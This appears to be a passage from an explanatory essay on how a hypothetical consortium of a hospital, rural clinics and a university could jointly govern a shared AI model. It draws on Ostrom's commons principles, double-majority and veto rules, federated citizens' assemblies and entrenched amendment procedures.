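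thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A consortium can look up which level an OpenAI rule belongs to. With a document that leaves more to the model's judgment, it may have to run tests to find out how much room it has.

The members could avoid a company's limits by running an open model such as Apertus. They would then set the outer bounds themselves, and would have to do the training and testing needed to keep the model within them.

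### Steering a model towards a perspective

Clinic nurses and hospital staff took "respect the patient's family" to mean different things. One way to serve both is steerable pluralism, a term Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 for a model's ability to answer faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies. They distinguished it from presenting the whole range of reasonable views in one answer, and from varying answers so that each view appears as often as it does in the population.

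A daughter who writes to ask about her father's medicines has little use for a survey of opinions on family involvement. She also shouldn't get a welcoming reply one day and a refusal the next because the staff are split 60 to 40. A steerable model would apply the clinics' meaning to the clinics' patients and the hospital's meaning to the hospital's patients.

OpenAI treats this kind of steering as a reason to prefer defaults to fixed rules. It says a user or developer can change the model's tone, depth, format and even point of view, but can set aside truthfulness and objectivity only by an explicit instruction, so that the change stays visible. Infobae reports that under the October 2026 version, the model should not assume that someone wants a particular perspective because it thinks they would like to hear it. It may use priorities a person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours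 when comparing job offers, if it tells them and lets them correct it. The clinics should likewise write their perspective down, so that the model does not stereotype a patient by guessing her values from her village.

Equal permission to steer the model doesn't guarantee equal results. Suppose the members write 200 test questions, and each member's staff judge whether the answers reflect the perspective they specified. If hospital staff accept 90% of their answers and clinic nurses accept 70% of theirs, the clinics have less discretion in practice. A likely cause is that the shared weights reflect more of the hospital's way of speaking. More local fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

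Steering also moves some disagreements without resolving them. Someone must choose the perspective for the clinics, whose staff may be split 55 to 45. A model that could adopt any perspective could adopt a dangerous one, so the consortium still needs to limit what members may specify.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people ruin whatever they hold in common. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the damage, so every herder adds too many. The consortium's cluster could be overused in the same way if anyone could submit unlimited jobs.

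The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, and found communities that had governed them for generations without privatising them or submitting to outside control. In 1990 she listed eight principles that lasting arrangements usually followed and failed ones usually violated.

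*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles to AI. It crosses them with five resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) to make a grid of 40 cells, then places ten common types of institution on the grid. Models and datasets can need such rules even though copying them takes nothing from anyone else, because people have limited time to clean data, document models and keep them running. Shared work of this kind can fail in the same way as a shared pasture.

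For the consortium, the principles could mean this:

| Principle | A version for the consortium |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | The agreement names the members, the cluster, the model and the data they pool |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with contributions that match benefits | Clinics' questions go first by day, and long training runs wait for the night |
| Collective choice | People who must follow a rule can take part in changing it |
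| Monitoring | Engineers publish each member's computing hours and error rates, and answer to the members |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with repetition and harm |
| Cheap, quick resolution of conflicts | A panel hears disputes within days |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Health regulators accept the members' power to make their own rules |
| Nested layers | Sites, members, the consortium and public bodies each handle some decisions |

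A federated health consortium is one of Garrido-Merchán's ten types. Its members keep patients' records on their own premises, train the model there, and send back only the changes to its weights. The consortium has strong boundaries and monitoring because everyone can see who takes part and what they contribute. How much collective choice it offers depends on whether the members jointly decide what to train the model for.

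Its weak point is sanctions, because the only thing members can do about one that sends corrupted updates is exclude it. Ostrom's principle calls for more gradual sanctions, which matter particularly in the hypothetical consortium because excluding the clinics would cut off patients who did nothing wrong. The members could first warn the clinics, then refuse their updates until an engineer has inspected them, then withdraw their spare computing hours while keeping their access to clinical answers. Exclusion would come last, with enough notice for the clinics to find another system.

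Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons lasts only if it covers several resources. Members who govern a model together but rent all their computing power from one supplier can lose control when the supplier raises its prices. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Garrido-Merchán scores the field on a four-point scale, based on a personal reading of published work, and describes the result as a map, not a measurement. The paper does not follow AI institutions over time to see which survive. Ostrom's evidence came from pastures and fisheries, where users can often see what their neighbours take.

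The principle of nested layers leads to what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority share the work and none controls everything. Rost notes that such systems offer diversity, backup and room for experiment, all of which a single higher authority would reduce. If the hospital runs at 3 and the clinics at 7 for six months, the members can see how many urgent cases each site misses at its setting, which they could not learn from a single setting of 5. They would have to interpret the figures carefully, because the sites also treat different patients.

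### The right to refuse a system

A member who can choose among settings still has to use the system, but some communities claim the authority to refuse it. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that tribal governments and municipalities in the United States should be able to authorise AI systems within their own domains, attach conditions to them or reject them.

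Mei and Broyde argue that a program that allocates benefits or assesses criminal risk for a government exercises public power, so the people subject to it must authorise it through bodies that represent them. They borrow the form of this authorisation from Johannes Althusius, an early seventeenth-century political thinker who described a political community as a union of smaller ones that keep their own institutions.

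The argument is strongest for tribal governments. Under American law, their sovereignty over their internal affairs is inherent and does not come from the Constitution. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let federal courts override a tribe's membership rule. In *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), it upheld the prosecution of two non-Indians who ran a bar on a reservation after the tribe had denied them a licence. Mei and Broyde infer that when a tribe uses algorithms to enrol members, distribute benefits or preserve its language, the tribe alone should govern those algorithms, even if non-members also use them.

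Municipalities have less independent authority. The Constitution reserves powers to the states, and towns and cities exercise some of them under state law, so a state may be able to take those powers back. Mei and Broyde cite Jersey City, whose council in 2025 banned landlords from using AI to set rents. They would also give tenant councils in public housing a voice, and sometimes a veto, though the federal rules they cite require landlords only to give tenants' concerns "reasonable consideration".

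A right to refuse means little if the penalty for refusing is too severe. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear enough for a state to accept knowingly, and in 2012 it compared one threat to withdraw funds to a "gun to the head". Mei and Broyde apply this reasoning to proposals that would have denied states broadband money if they regulated AI. The consortium could draw a similar line. Clinics that decline the tool that marks urgent cases can fairly lose the computing hours set aside for it, but they have no real choice if declining means losing the whole cluster.

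This legal argument is not settled law. The cases concerned banks, schools, liquor and tribal membership, and a court could decide that software on a shared cluster is different. Mei and Broyde also do not say what should happen when one municipality refuses a system that the state's police already use, or when a veto by a tenants' council would amount to an unlawful transfer of public power.

It also matters what a community refuses. Suppose the clinic network includes a clinic on a reservation. The tribal government could keep the model out of that clinic with little effect on the hospital. It might also want to keep its members' records out of the training data. Garrido-Merchán describes a movement for Indigenous data sovereignty whose principles give communities collective authority over data about them, even where outsiders would prefer open access. The tribe would have to use this authority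 before training begins, because engineers cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. If the tribe also wanted to stop the hospital from using the model on tribal members who come to the city, it would be claiming authority over the hospital's practice, and the hospital and those patients would have claims too.

The consortium would also have to give members another way to reach services that run through the shared model. If doctors can refer patients to specialists only through the model, a clinic that refuses it can't make those referrals.

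### Capture, weak safety floors and duplicated cost

James Madison argued in 1787 that one faction can dominate a small society more easily than a large one. A drug company might find it easier to win over the three people who choose the clinics' retrieval sources than a council with members from every institution. Local authority can also harm people inside the community. The decision in *Santa Clara Pueblo* left in place a membership rule that excluded the children of women who married outside the tribe but not the children of men who did.

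Central control has a corresponding danger, because anyone who captures the centre can influence every member. Suppose each of three members independently has a 10% chance of falling under a vendor's influence, and a central council has a 5% chance. On average, 0.3 members are affected with local control and 0.15 with central control. But the chance that all three are affected is 0.1% with local control and 5% with central control. If one vendor is trying to influence all three members, their risks are no longer independent and local control loses much of this advantage.

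The consortium can reduce the danger while still leaving the decision to each member. It can require each member to publish its operator instructions and list of sources, and let staff and patients appeal to people outside that member. Neither measure helps if nobody reads the lists, so someone at another member should have the job of checking them.

Another objection is that members with room to choose will choose too little safety. The range from 3 to 7 addressed problems caused by differences between members, but some harms depend instead on the least careful member. Suppose each of the three members has a 2% chance each year of letting an intruder into the cluster. The chance that at least one does is 5.9%. If one member cuts corners and raises its own chance to 10%, the combined chance rises to 13.6%, and the other two could not bring it below 10% even with perfect security. For harms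 like this, the consortium needs a floor, a jointly set minimum that members may exceed.

Floors work well for encryption and passwords, where more protection is nearly always safer. They are harder to apply to urgent cases, because a high setting catches more emergencies but also produces false alarms, which lead staff to ignore the warnings. The consortium therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum for that setting. The joint team should enforce floors in software that the members do not control, because a local engineer can delete a floor that exists only as a sentence in the operator instructions.

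Decentralisation also duplicates work. Oates assumed that central supply is no cheaper than local supply, but for AI it often is. Someone has to write and test each local version and check it after every update. In the example of urgent cases, the best range saves 8 compared with a common setting when k is 2, but only 2 when k is 4. If a second version costs 5 to maintain, it is worth having only in the first case. Running the collective also takes time, and Garrido-Merchán counts this overhead among the main reasons that shared governance fails. A network of small clinics, for example, may be unable to spare a nurse for the meetings where it would defend its discretion.

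Much of this cost depends on the method, since two sets of instructions for one model are far cheaper to maintain than two fine-tuned models. The members can also share a set of test questions and add a few for each site's own rules. Some duplication is worth paying for because it protects against a faulty update. If the clinics wait a month before installing an update, they can keep answering urgent questions while the engineers repair the hospital's version.

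## Joint decisions by institutions that keep their own authority

The members must choose a shared model together, however much discretion each has. Suppose the engineers propose replacing the current model with a newer one, and the cluster can run only one of them. The hospital, the clinics and the university then need to reach a single decision by a method all three can accept before they know whose choice will win.

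### When the members and the staff disagree

One method is to let each member's staff vote and then follow the majority of the members.

| | Yes | No | Member's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| Clinics | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| University | 0 | 100 | No |
| All staff | 102 | 198 | |

The replacement passes by two members to one, although only 34% of the staff want it. In *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) call this the compound majority paradox, or referendum paradox. They note that it has occurred in elections in the United States, Britain and France.

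The paradox arises because voting in tiers ignores margins, so the clinics' 51 to 49 vote counts as much as the university's 100 to 0. With many members of equal size, a proposal can pass with the support of just over a quarter of all voters, if they make up just over half of the staff in just over half of the members. If each member's own vote depended on a majority of its departments, the minimum would fall to about an eighth.

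Such conflicts need not be rare. If a consortium had three large members of equal size and all their staff voted by tossing a fair coin, the two counts would disagree about 16% of the time. Real staff don't vote at random, and the two counts will nearly always agree on a lopsided question. But a consortium should expect the counts to disagree sometimes when its staff are closely divided.

### A double majority and its price

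Under a double majority rule, a proposal needs a majority of the members and a majority of all the staff. The new model fails this test because 198 of the 300 staff oppose it.

A double majority also blocks some popular proposals. Earlier, the staff voted by 155 to 145 to let the model draft replies to patients, but a double majority would have blocked the plan because only the hospital had a majority in favour. More extremely, if the hospital and the clinics each reject a new model by 51 to 49 and the university approves it by 100 to 0, the proposal fails with 66% of the staff in support. The rule stops 34% of the staff from imposing a new model, but it can also let 34% keep the old one. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, a proposal would pass about 42% of the time instead of 50%. This bias towards the current model is reasonable if a bad replacement would do more harm than a delay, but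 not if the current model's advice is already going out of date.

The result also depends on how the consortium counts people. It could let each member cast a vote on behalf of all its patients, much as EuroHPC counts the populations of states. The hospital has 90,000 of the 140,000 patients, so nothing could pass without it. Either of the other members could complete a majority with the hospital, so power would be distributed just as the Banzhaf index showed for votes weighted by funding. Counting individual ballots avoids this because the people at the hospital can disagree with one another.

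A less restrictive rule would require support from a majority of all staff and at least 30% of each member's staff. This would block the replacement that nobody at the university wants, but allow the model to draft replies to patients, which 80%, 45% and 30% of the three groups supported. A member could veto a proposal only if more than 70% of its staff opposed it.

### How much agreement to require

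In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked how much agreement a person would want a group to require before it could act. They distinguished two kinds of expected cost. External costs are those a person bears because of other people's actions, including decisions others make against that person's wishes. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

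If a of a group's N members must agree, the best rule minimises

C(a) + D(a)

where C is the external cost and D is the decision-making cost. C falls as a rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because people will not consent to a decision that harms them. D rises with a, and it rises steeply near unanimity. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains that when a proposal needs only some of the votes and one supporter demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. When it needs every vote, each voter has a monopoly on something the rest must have. Buchanan and Tullock expect voters to gain in proportion to "their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness".

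Suppose the consortium has grown to nine members. Reaching agreement among *a* of them takes each member 36/(10 − *a*) days of work a year. Each member also expects some harm from being outvoted. This harm is equivalent to 1.5 days of work for small purchases, 4 for updates and 20 for replacing the model, multiplied by the number of members whose consent the rule does not require.

| Members who must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Total for small purchases | Total for updates | Total for replacing the model |
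| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 23.2 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 21 | 69 |
| 7 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 52 |
| 8 | 18 | 19.5 | 22 | 38 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A simple majority is best for small purchases, seven of the nine members for updates, and unanimity for replacing the model. In this theory, simple majority is just one of many possible thresholds, and the right one depends on how much a decision could hurt those who lose. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could take away established rights. In their example, a town landowner may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to use land in a way the rules forbid. If even a demanding rule leaves people worse off than acting separately, they should not hand the decision to the group.

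The theory works best when people do not know which side of future disputes they will be on. The clinics know that they are small, poor and rural, so they can expect to be outvoted more often than the hospital and will want a higher threshold. Unanimity reduces external costs to zero, but it can still leave a member stuck with a failing model because another member refuses to replace it. Buchanan and Tullock count the loss from agreements never reached as a decision-making cost, so under unanimity that cost is higher than the hours spent in meetings would suggest.

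*The Bicameral Legislature*, another chapter of their book, argues that a two-house parliament introduces "a qualified rule of unanimity" if every interest group has to join the coalition that carries both houses. A double majority can protect minorities in the same way, but only because its two counts group people differently. A second count that always gave the same result as the first would add work without protecting anyone.

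### The price of unanimity

If each of N members independently objects to a proposal with probability p, the chance that nobody objects is

(1 − p)^N

If each member independently has a one in ten chance of not agreeing (p = 0.1), three members will all agree 73% of the time, but twenty-seven will all agree only 6% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of passing with 3 members | Chance of passing with 27 members |
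| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees | 73% | 6% |
| All but one agree | 97% | 23% |
| At least three-quarters agree | 73% | 99% |

A rule that ignores a single objection helps a small group much more than a large one. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) calls this "unanimity minus a constant" and found no definitive example of it in use, only an unsourced claim that larger Masonic lodges need two black balls to reject a candidate. Proportional thresholds are easier to find. For example, an amendment to the United States Constitution needs ratification by three-quarters of the states. The consortium has only three members, so a three-quarters rule would require unanimity, and it will have few thresholds to choose from until it grows.

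The figures assume that objections are independent. If the members tend to dislike the same proposals, unanimity is easier to reach, and in the extreme case where they always object together, 27 members agree 90% of the time. Bargaining makes unanimity harder to reach, because a member that likes a proposal may still object to get something in return. The one-in-ten figure leaves out such objections.

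Vetoes over data can cause similar problems. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) proposes separate cooperative trusts for health, educational and commercial data, each of which could refuse to share with the others. The legal scholar Michael Heller has argued that people underuse a resource when too many owners can each forbid its use. Garrido Merchán concedes that the trusts might in this way block beneficial uses of combined data, such as public health surveillance or educational research, but he accepts slower, negotiated sharing to prevent any single authority from combining everyone's records.

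### Vetoes and what happens without a decision

Suppose the developers of the current model will stop repairing its security faults on 30 June, and the members cannot agree on a replacement. A veto favours whoever likes the old model if it keeps running, but favours whoever can best manage without it if the engineers have to switch it off on that date. Say the clinics lose 40 days of staff time for each month without a model, the hospital loses 10 and the university loses 2. The university can hold out for the replacement it prefers, and the clinics will probably give in first.

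Neither default is neutral, so the members should choose one while they are still on good terms. For instance, they could agree that after 30 June the old model may summarise records on an isolated part of the cluster but may not advise on doses or urgent cases. This would spread the inconvenience among the members and give them all a reason to keep negotiating.

The members can also choose among several powers to object:

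| Power | What an objecting member can do | What happens if the members still disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full veto | Block any joint proposal | The default applies indefinitely |
| Vital-interest veto | Block a proposal that threatens an interest on an agreed list | The default applies if the claim is valid; otherwise the majority prevails |
| Delaying veto | Postpone a proposal for a fixed time | The majority's decision takes effect when the time is up |
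| Right to leave | Withdraw from the consortium | The remaining members go ahead without it |

A full veto lets the clinics reject a model that stops working when their internet connection fails. They could also use it to block a model they like until the hospital gives them more computing time, and the other members may not be able to tell the two uses apart. A full veto gives every member the same power, whatever its size, while the proportional veto core gives larger groups more vetoes.

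Limiting vetoes to vital interests makes deadlock less likely. If only one objection in five concerns an interest on the list, each member can block 2% of proposals instead of 10%, and the chance that 27 members let a proposal through rises from 6% to 58%. But almost anything can affect patient safety, including how much time the university gets on the cluster. If every objector claims a vital interest and nobody can challenge the claim, the chance falls back to 6%. Letting the majority judge such claims may make the veto fail just when a member needs it. In 1966, European governments informally agreed to seek unanimity when a country's very important interests were at stake, but in 1982 the others outvoted Britain on farm prices despite its objection. The consortium could instead ask an outside panel a narrow question, such as whether the new model would prevent the clinics from meeting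 their legal duties.

A delaying veto gives a minority time to change people's minds or prepare for a decision it dislikes. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year. The clinics could use a 90-day delay to test a new model on rural cases. But if the three members could impose their delays one after another, they could postpone a decision for 270 days, so the delays should run at the same time. A delay is little help against irreversible harm, such as training the model on records that a member wanted to exclude. It is also dangerous when action is urgent, so security repairs should be exempt.

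### The right to leave

A member that can leave does not have to accept a decision it finds intolerable, and the others can still act. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) describes many decentralised online platforms that work this way. Users who dislike one community's rules can join another, but the communities usually have no formal say in decisions about the whole platform. In the paper's terms, these platforms favour "exit" over "voice".

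The right to leave is most useful to members that have an alternative. If the university left, the hospital and the clinics would have to replace 49% of the budget. If they split the whole cost in their current ratio of 50 to 1, the hospital would pay 98% and the clinics 2%, about double what each pays now. If the clinics left, the others would lose only 1% of the budget, but the clinics' patients would no longer have the model. The university can therefore threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a proposal, and this threat may work like a veto even if the agreement gives no member one.

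Garrido Merchán calls this structural capture, meaning control through the ability to withdraw something the others depend on. Formal capture means acquiring votes, vetoes or claims on a surplus. Equal votes can prevent formal capture but not structural capture. He proposes obtaining each essential input from several suppliers, so that the group can survive the loss of any one, but admits that this may be impossible for advanced chips at present. It also matters whether a contribution is permanent. In a dispute, the university could stop lending computing time on its own machines at any moment, but it could not take back processors it had given to the consortium outright.

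One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an advocacy document, calls for a Global AI Assembly in which no single powerful nation could block action. The assembly would not need every country to take part, but it would need enough cooperation among the states that control the supply of advanced chips. Those states would have no formal veto, but if enough of them stopped cooperating, the assembly would lose one of its main means of enforcement.

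Members can make leaving less disruptive by requiring a year's notice and letting a departing member take a copy of the shared weights and its own records. But because training is hard to undo, a member that may later want its data back should settle the terms of training before it joins.

### Assemblies that draw members from other assemblies

So far the staff or the managers have made the joint decisions. Patients could take part through a citizens' assembly, in which volunteers chosen by lot deliberate before reaching a conclusion. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how several assemblies could form a joint one. Every member of the joint assembly (the parent) must already belong to one of the local assemblies (its children). Parents can form higher-level assemblies in the same way.

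Let n be the number of seats in every assembly. Halpern and colleagues want the lottery to have three properties:

- Individual representation: everyone in the population that an assembly represents has the same chance of a seat, which is n divided by the size of that population.
- Ex ante child representation: on average, each child assembly gets at least its proportional share of the parent's seats.
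- Ex post child representation: in every draw, each child gets at least that share rounded down to a whole number, so an unlucky draw cannot leave it badly underrepresented.

The simplest case is a tree, in which each person belongs to one local assembly and each assembly has at most one parent. The organisers then proceed as follows:

1. Draw n members at random for each local assembly.
2. Working upwards, calculate each child's proportional share of its parent's seats and use a lottery to round the shares to whole numbers. The lottery must match each share on average, never give a child less than its share rounded down, and always fill exactly n seats.
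3. Fill each child's seats in the parent by drawing at random from the child's assembly.

Suppose all the patients sign up, 90,000 at the hospital, 40,000 at the clinics and 10,000 at the university, and every assembly has 20 seats. The lottery in step 2 could work like this:

| | Hospital | Clinics | University |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact share of the 20 seats | 12.86 | 5.71 | 1.43 |
| Result with probability 4/7 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
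| Result with probability 2/7 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Result with probability 1/7 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

A clinic patient has a 1 in 2,000 chance of joining the clinics' assembly. The clinics get 5.71 of the 20 joint seats on average, so each member of their assembly has a 2 in 7 chance of getting one. The patient's overall chance of getting a joint seat is therefore 1 in 7,000, the same as everyone else's.

Halpern and colleagues prove that this method has all three properties for every tree. The two properties that concern child assemblies follow directly from the rounding in step 2. For individual representation, let N₀ be the population of a person's local assembly, and N₁ to Nₖ the populations of the assemblies above it. The organisers round the seats separately for each parent, so the average chances along the path multiply:

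(n / N₀) × (N₀ / N₁) × (N₁ / N₂) × … × (Nₖ₋₁ / Nₖ) = n / Nₖ

The other terms cancel, so each person's chance of a seat depends only on the number of seats and the size of the top-level population. If the consortium joined another with 60,000 patients, each of the 200,000 people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seat in the new assembly.

The problem is harder if some people are patients of both the hospital and the clinics, because they have two routes into the joint assembly. Halpern and colleagues count half of each such person towards the hospital's share of seats and half towards the clinics'. They prove that in some such cases, no method that allots the seats separately from the draws for the child assemblies can give both an equal chance to everyone and the proper average share to each child assembly.

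A different method achieves both, but it does not guarantee the third property. When each assembly has one seat, the organisers rank everyone in a single random order, and each assembly takes the highest-ranked person in its population. The highest-ranked person in a parent assembly's population must also rank highest in at least one child assembly's population, so the parent's member always sits on a child assembly too. For larger assemblies, the organisers use several random orders and replace anyone drawn twice with someone from the populations of exactly the same local assemblies. This requires at least n people in each combination of populations that occurs.

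People might want to organise by topic as well as by region. For this structure, Halpern and colleagues prove that a more complex method has the first two properties under mild conditions and misses the third by at most one seat. It is not known whether all three can always be achieved together. In tests on 6,400 randomly generated structures, a computer search found a suitable lottery for all but 15, for which it did not finish. These simulations show that the lotteries are feasible, but not how well real assemblies would work together.

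The consortium would still face practical difficulties. A local assembly's population includes only the people who sign up, not everyone the member serves. If 5% of the patients at the hospital and the university sign up but only 2% of those at the clinics, the clinics' average share falls from 5.7 seats to 2.8. Even with full sign-up, hospital patients hold 12 or 13 of the 20 seats, so proportional representation alone does not protect the clinics from being outvoted. Halpern and colleagues also note that someone has to pay for the assemblies and run them, and that their model covers only a single draw. A group could be unlucky repeatedly as the organisers replace members over the years.

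### Delegates who carry instructions

Garrido Merchán proposes a different way to connect assemblies. All members of a local data trust may attend its assembly, which sends a delegate to a federation council with specific instructions. Delegates may not compromise beyond those instructions, and their assemblies can recall them at any time. The council coordinates the assemblies but cannot make rules for them, and any assembly may leave and keep its own internal government. The proposal is a strict version of Ostrom's idea of nested institutions because all authority stays with the local assemblies.

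These rules suit decisions that members can make separately, but they can cause deadlock over a shared model. Suppose the hospital tells its delegate to accept model A or B, the clinics will accept only B, and the university will accept A or C. No model is acceptable to all three. The delegates might find a fourth that everyone would like, but they would need their assemblies' approval before agreeing to it. If the assemblies meet every six weeks and raise a new objection each time, the members could spend months on a choice that the delegates could have made in an afternoon. More flexible instructions would help, such as the clinics saying that they prefer B but will accept any model that keeps working without an internet connection.

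People chosen by lot can change their minds when they hear new evidence, because nobody has told them how to vote. That freedom also makes them less accountable, since other patients did not choose them and, in the scheme Halpern and colleagues describe, cannot recall them. The clinics' delegate can lose the job within days for ignoring the clinics' wishes, or for acting on something learned in the meeting that the clinics' assembly has not heard. The support for the two proposals also differs. Halpern and colleagues prove that their lotteries distribute seats as intended, whereas Garrido Merchán presents his formal propositions as philosophical arguments, not mathematical results. Neither shows that the resulting decisions would be good.

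The consortium could have an assembly drawn by lot compare the models and recommend one, which the members could then approve or reject by a double majority. One Project similarly suggests using citizens' assemblies for difficult questions of value and direct votes to ratify the results of deliberation. The delegates would mainly be useful for working out how each member should carry out the decision.

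### Who may change the voting rule

A double majority protects the university only as long as the other members cannot abolish that rule. If a majority of the members can amend the consortium's agreement, the hospital and the clinics, each divided 51 to 49, could vote to drop the requirement for a majority of all staff and then vote to replace the model, both times by two votes to one. An amendment rule should therefore be at least as demanding as the rules it can change.

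Many constitutions are entrenched, which means that changing them takes a more demanding procedure than changing ordinary rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that manage buildings, includes entrenchment in its definition of a constitution. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for economies of AI agents, has three tiers of rules, each governing the one below. Humans write the top tier, which the agents cannot alter. The middle tier sets the procedures, and the agents write the bottom tier.

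The consortium could adopt three tiers too:

| Tier | Examples | Who must agree to a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic guarantees | Each member's domain of authority, the right to leave, a patient's right to refuse | All members, after consulting patients |
| Procedures | Voting thresholds, delays, defaults | All but one of the members and 60% of all staff |
| Ordinary decisions | Updates, night hours, purchases | The majority that the procedures require |

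With three members, "all but one" means two, which is also a simple majority, but the requirement for 60% of the staff still makes the procedures harder to change than a double majority would. The guarantees need unanimity, which will be harder to reach as the consortium grows. If each member independently objects one time in ten, the chance of agreement falls from 73% with three members to 28% with 12. The top tier should therefore be short and leave out anything likely to need adjustment, such as the members' shares of the budget.

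Raising a threshold needs its own safeguard. If a simple majority could introduce a unanimity rule, a group of 151 staff could get its favourite model adopted, vote for unanimity the next day, and then need only one loyal supporter to block any replacement. The members can prevent this by requiring any increase in a threshold to pass at the new, higher threshold, so that a unanimity rule would itself need unanimous support.

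Members also find it easier to judge a voting rule fairly when they don't know whom it will help. The research agenda on AI agents in buildings describes constitutional choice as choosing rules "under ignorance of the future". A consortium can create some of this ignorance by having amendments take effect two years after they pass, when the current dispute about the model will probably be over. The delay would be harmful if the rule stopped working, for example because a member had closed and could no longer vote, so the agreement should provide for such emergencies.

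Whoever runs the voting software can change the rules without an amendment. If one engineer at the university can alter the code that counts the ballots or installs the winning model, that engineer can bypass the formal threshold. The definition in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* requires a separate mechanism to enforce the rules on the agents they bind. The consortium could require technical staff at two different members to approve changes to the voting and installation software, and keep a public record that the third member can check.
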